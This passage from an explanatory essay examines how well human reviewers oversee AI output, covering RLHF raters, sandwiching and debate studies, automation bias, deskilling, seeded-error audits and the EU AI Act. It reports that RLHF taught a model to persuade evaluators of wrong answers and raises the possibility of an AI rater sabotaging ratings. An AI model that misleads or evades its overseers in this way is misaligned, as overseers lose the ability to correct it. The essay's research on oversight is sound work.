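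If anchoring is serious, the museum can show only parallels, without the candidates, for the next batch and compare the results. If the epigraphers ignore the model, the museum can show them their scores on the hidden stretches. In either case, it should publish the first answers alongside the final ones so a later editor can see which restorations an epigrapher reached without the model.

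## What the evidence means for oversight by human judgement

The museum can test its epigraphers because it knows which letters it has hidden. Many plans for safe AI also rely on a person to approve, rate or correct a model's output, often without such a test. For example, developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate the model's answers and developers adjust the model to produce more answers like the highly rated ones. If the raters approve a plausible mistake, they train the model to repeat it.

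As models improve, they answer more questions that human raters could not answer themselves. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people judge AI work they could not reliably judge unaided.

### Which lessons carry over

Someone who rates a current model's answers works under several of the conditions that caused trouble for experts. The model is often better at the task than she is, and when that was true in studies, people working with the model did worse on average than the model alone. Its errors are rare, and the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study took less care when the model was more accurate. Its answers read well, and professional translators working without highlights missed more than half of the planted errors in fluent drafts. She may also have only a few minutes to judge an answer that would take hours to check.

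In other ways, raters' conditions are mostly worse than those of translators and radiologists. A translator can read the source and a radiologist can look at the scan, but a rater may be unable to check an answer, like the museum visitors who knew no Spanish. A rater's mistake can also affect every later answer of the same kind, whereas a radiologist who misses an error harms one patient.

The biggest difference between restoration models and models trained with RLHF is what their training rewards. Assael and colleagues trained Ithaca to recover hidden letters, so it got no reward for a wrong guess that looked convincing. If raters like a wrong answer, RLHF rewards it as much as a right one. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that training on an imperfect measure of human approval led a model to persuade evaluators even when it was wrong.

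Training a model on human judgement can make its remaining errors harder for people to catch, even without anything like an intention to deceive. Suppose half of a model's wrong answers are obvious and half are subtle, and raters catch 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. Overall, they catch 50%. Training then removes most of the errors they catch, until nine out of ten that remain are subtle. The same raters, working just as hard, now catch 18%. The expert studies may therefore underestimate the problem, because most of the models in them had not learned from the judgement of the people who checked them.

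### Two encouraging early results

The first experiments on scalable oversight had encouraging results. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) used a design called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which the model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts, and ask ordinary people to get reliable answers from the model. The researchers then check those answers against the experts' answers or an answer key.

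In a study by Bowman and colleagues, five people answered 100 difficult exam questions, and another five answered 100 questions about short stories that they had no time to read in full. They could chat with an AI assistant that often made mistakes. With its help they scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone, and up to 36 points higher than they had scored unaided. This is synergy, but the scores come from only eight people. The study left out the best participant in each group, who had beaten the model without help, because its design requires people who know less than the model.

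A later reanalysis, in Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, suggests a less impressive explanation for the exam questions. People who exchanged more than one message with the assistant were less likely to be right than those who sent one or none. They may simply have answered the questions they knew and followed the assistant on the rest. (Hard questions probably also led to longer conversations, so the pattern doesn't prove this.)

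That strategy can produce synergy even if nobody catches an error. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest, which gives her a score of 55%. The model is right 65% of the time, both on the questions she knows and on the others. If she follows it whenever she doesn't know the answer, she scores 79%, well above either alone. But once a model also knows everything she knows, the strategy adds nothing to the model's own score. The strategy also doesn't explain the gain on the short stories, as Recchia and colleagues acknowledge.

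The other hopeful result came from debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), the debaters could read a story that the judges could not. Software checked whether each quotation came from the story. People judged correctly 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after questioning a single adviser, and 60% with no help.

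The researchers also selected more persuasive arguments and tested them on a model acting as judge. The judge became more accurate with debates but less accurate with a single adviser, because the adviser's case for wrong answers improved faster than its case for right ones. This is a reason to worry about ordinary chatbots, which usually work as single advisers.

Two features of the experiment made the judges look better than they would in ordinary oversight, though. The verified quotations gave them facts they could trust, which raters often lack. The single adviser also argued for the wrong answer half the time, so the judges had good reason to be suspicious. Someone reviewing a good model sees mistakes far less often and so has less reason to suspect them.

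### When the model is usually right

Recchia and colleagues ran two studies that come closer to that situation. They told participants that the model was right most of the time but not always. It answered 75% of the questions correctly. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine or surgery, and Lojban, an invented language that almost nobody speaks.

In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions, discussed them with a chatbot from 2023, and answered them again. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. Participants scored 55% before the conversation and 71% after it, but they would have scored higher by always agreeing with the model.

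Each participant had one question on which the model's original answer was wrong, and they corrected it in 72 of 192 cases, or about 38%. Since they got 71% of all questions right, they must have kept about 82% of the model's right answers. They fixed errors on about 9% of all questions and rejected right answers on about 13%.

The 38% overstates how often participants corrected the chatbot themselves. In 20 of the 72 cases, the chatbot had switched to arguing for the right answer. In 40, about one in five of all its wrong answers, the participant noticed a contradiction or worked out the right answer from what the chatbot said. A model whose mistakes were consistent would give people fewer chances to do this.

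Arguments for both sides helped somewhat. People who read them scored 73% overall, against 69% for the others, but this difference was not statistically reliable. They were also more accurate on the questions that the model got wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

The second study removed several possible reasons for poor checking. The researchers paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, participants gave an initial opinion, read an answer written by GPT-4, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also received a list from GPT-4 of things to look up.

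People given the list of suggestions scored 73%, and those without it scored 74%. Experts who examined the lists thought only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to help. A separate group of ten people, who did the research without seeing any AI answer, also scored 73%. Two of the ten did better than all 106 people in the main study, and two did worse than nearly all of them. With only ten people this is a rough comparison, but it gives no sign that the AI's answer improved the work of people in the main study.

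Doing their own research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answer when it was wrong. This happened even among the later participants, who earned a $15 bonus for nearly every correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements. Someone who checks three statements and finds them all true may come to trust the conclusion, even though the mistake is in a fourth.

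Part of the rise in confidence may not have come from the AI, since people who researched alone were also wrong on about a quarter of the questions. Some of the sources they found were probably confusing. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that a reviewer with enough time and an internet connection will find the errors.

### Newer tests of debate

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate in five experiments with 507 people, about half of whom started with a false belief about the topic. They judged claims about little-known science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft and "mirror life" (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and they had no text to quote from that was hidden from the judges.

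Judges who read a debate improved their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while the accuracy of those with a single adviser went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group's gain is unlikely to be chance, but the group started lower and finished not far above the 50% expected from tossing a coin. With roughly 80 to 90 people in each group, the difference between the two groups' final scores could easily be chance.

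Combining several judges' votes helped more than discussion did. When small groups read a debate and then voted, with confident members' votes counting for more, they were right 65.3% of the time. Discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the conversation and 62.2% after it. The benefit of combining votes is consistent with the calculation for editors who restore a text independently.

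Weaker AI models were less dependable judges. Debate made GPT-5.2 more accurate but seemed to make Claude Sonnet 4 less accurate. However, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), which used claims about COVID-19, found that models imitating particular kinds of people judged debates more accurately than people did (78.5% compared with 70.1%). Whether a model can replace the human judge seems to depend on the model and the topic.

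### Evidence without a verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied a task that AI companies need done, checking whether a chatbot's sentences are true. They used 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini, each labelled by careful human raters. An AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of them correctly, and ordinary raters judged 75.1% correctly. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, its accuracy was only 60.5%, and people did better.

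The researchers then gave raters different parts of the fact-checker's output for those difficult sentences. Nobody has made the similar comparison with historians, between parallels alone and predictions alone.

Showing raters only search results and quoted evidence worked best. Where the fact-checker's hidden verdict was right, these raters scored 79.3%, against 71.3% for unaided raters. Where the verdict was wrong, they scored 64.0%, against 61.5%, so there was no sign of anchoring. Raters who also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict scored 86% where the verdict was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters where it was wrong. A short debate between two versions of the fact-checker neither helped nor misled raters. They may have ignored it because they could search the web themselves.

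Jain and colleagues got the best result by using the fact-checking model's verdict on sentences where its confidence was high and having several people with the evidence vote on the rest. This combination was right 91.3% of the time. It achieved synergy with a model that was much better than the average rater, but it depended on knowing where the model was weak, and the model's high-confidence mistakes still went uncorrected.

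### How much an approval is worth

In practice, human oversight often means somebody looks at an output and signs it off. Suppose a model is right 99% of the time, and a reviewer approves 99% of its right outputs. The table shows what happens at three correction rates, counting a rejected error as corrected.

| Reviewer's correction rate | Share of all outputs she approves | Errors per 10,000 approved outputs |
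|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.0% | 101 |
| 25% | 98.8% | 76 |
| 90% | 98.1% | 10 |

Without a reviewer, there would be 100 errors per 10,000 outputs. The reviewer in the first row removes none of them and the one in the last row removes 90, yet their approval rates differ by less than one percentage point. A manager who sees only the approval rate can't tell which reviewer is effective, and neither can a customer who hears that "a human reviewed every output".

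The number of complaints doesn't show whether human review works. If few errors are reported, the reviewer may be catching them, the model may be making few, or nobody may be noticing them. The last is more likely when the errors are convincing.

An organisation can measure a reviewer's correction rate directly by giving her a mix of seeded errors and outputs known to be right, as the museum does with its hidden stretches. If she catches 50 of 100 seeded errors, her true rate is probably between 40% and 60%. If she catches 60 out of 60, it is probably at least 95%. Without seeding, the organisation would need about 10,000 outputs from this model to get 100 errors, and somebody would have to find them all before her rate could be measured.

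The measured detection rate will be too high if the planted errors make the reviewer more alert than usual. Planting 100 errors among 5,000 outputs that already contain about 50 would triple the error rate, so it is better to plant a few a week over a long period.

When an organisation tests its reviewers by planting errors, good ones to use are real mistakes that an earlier reviewer approved, including omissions. The organisation should repeat the test whenever the model changes, especially if developers trained the new version on the reviewers' own ratings.

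Having a second reviewer check the same outputs gives a rough estimate of how many errors were missed, without the need to plant any. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 errors, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the errors that the first one found, so she probably finds about half of all errors, which puts the total near 30. Together they found 25 and missed about five. This estimate assumes that they miss errors independently. If both accept the same persuasive wrong answers, they have missed more than the estimate suggests.

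### The case for a weak reviewer

A reviewer who misses most errors may still prevent most of the harm. Gross errors, such as a medical report about the wrong patient or a translation that ends halfway through, are easy to catch. Suppose that 10 out of 100 errors are gross and would each cost $100,000, while the other 90 are subtle and would each cost $1,000. A reviewer who catches 95% of the gross errors and 17% of the subtle ones corrects only about 25% of all the errors, but prevents nearly 90% of the damage.

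This argument is good where the harmful errors are also the obvious ones, but often they are not. A missing "not" in a medical abstract is a small error that can be very harmful, and in the translation experiment only three of the six professionals without highlights restored it. Software can also catch some obvious errors more cheaply than people can. An organisation that relies on this argument should therefore measure correction rates separately for serious and minor errors.

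Defenders of human review also say that it makes somebody accountable. A patient or a court can ask a named person why she approved a decision, which may encourage her to be careful. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a condition called tracing, which is met when people can trace a system's behaviour back to a human who understood it and could influence it.

By that standard, a signature is not enough. A reviewer who has 30 seconds per case, or who could not have recognised the error, can take the blame for harm she could hardly have prevented. Accountability may also make her more cautious without making her more accurate. Two of the radiologists in the aneurysm study felt legally obliged to follow up marks even when they doubted them.

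There are good reasons to keep people involved even if models become better raters. Jain and colleagues point out that people are the authority on what people want, and that their values change. They also argue that an AI rater might one day sabotage the ratings, so developers should not depend on it completely. A person who is slower and less accurate than an AI can still be useful if her mistakes differ from the AI's.

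### Do reviewers lose their skill?

How often an expert corrects a model's errors depends partly on how well she would do the task without it. If she loses that skill, she will catch fewer errors even if she is still willing to disagree with the model.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues at four centres in Poland. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it for some examinations but not others. The researchers compared two sets of examinations done without AI, 795 from the three months before the software was introduced and 648 from the three months after.

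Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier patients and 22.4% of the later ones. The plausible range for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 28 years of experience.

The study didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. The later patients examined without AI may not all have been chosen at random, and they differed from the earlier group. More of them were men, who have more adenomas, so that difference wouldn't explain a drop in detection. But Zhou notes that the study didn't report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they search. If they were more rushed, they would have found fewer adenomas.

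Also, only one measure clearly fell. The average number of adenomas per patient dropped from 0.54 to 0.43, but that could be due to chance. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed, and doctors found six cancers before and eight after.

Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that the fall occurred in several centres and among most of the doctors, and "points to a genuine change in behavior". That description is fair, but a change in behaviour is not quite the same as a loss of skill. Doctors used to marks on the screen may search less actively without them. In another study that Zhou describes, doctors moved their eyes less when the software was on. Such a habit might disappear within weeks of switching the software off, while lost knowledge would take longer to rebuild. The Polish study did not test this.

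The software may still benefit patients overall. Across 44 randomised trials, doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients when they used AI and 36.7% when they did not. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that part of this gap could exist because doctors in those trials had become used to AI and did worse without it. That is possible, but Zhou considers it hard to support without knowing which doctors had already used the software.

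Practice can also make reviewers better. The raters in the fact-checking study came from one pool, and most of the groups in the middle round had AI help. Unaided raters scored 75.1% in the first round and 82.7% in the last, though some of the improvement may have come from weaker raters dropping out. In the last round, seeing the evidence no longer helped raters, and the version with the verdict and confidence score made them less accurate on the difficult sentences.

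These results can be reconciled because the raters were newcomers who still had a lot to learn, whereas the doctors already had decades of skill that they could lose. An organisation can find out whether its own reviewers are gaining or losing skill by having them do some cases without AI every few months. If it tests them only with AI, it will miss a decline when the model is good enough to make up for it.

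### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit, education and policing. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the company that provides a system must enable the people overseeing it to understand its limits, override it and stop it. The company must also enable them to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, a tendency known in the Act as automation bias.

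Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that the Act's provision on automation bias is the first in EU law to name a cognitive bias, but they think it asks for too little. It requires that reviewers can be aware of the bias, not that they resist it. This difference matters because the students in Skitka's study still followed many wrong instructions after a briefing on automation bias, and missed as many unannounced events as before.

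The duty also falls mainly on the wrong party, in their view. The provider designs the system, but the bias appears in the organisation that uses it, where workload, training and incentives all affect it. Another article requires that organisation to choose competent people to oversee the system, but the duty about automation bias applies only to the provider. That duty would also be hard to enforce, because proving that a reviewer relied too much on a system requires knowing the right decision, which is unknown in many cases.

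Article 14 does not apply yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect a few days earlier postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed areas such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own safety rules. Medical devices are in the second group, so much of the software radiologists use will probably have until 2028. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* adds that the EU can limit the Act's application where a product's own rules already contain similar requirements.

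Technical standards will specify what providers have to do. Laux and Ruschemeier recommend that these standards refer to current research on automation bias. A standard could also require organisations to test their reviewers with deliberately planted errors. This would also avoid the problem of proof, because the organisation knows the right decision for each error it planted.
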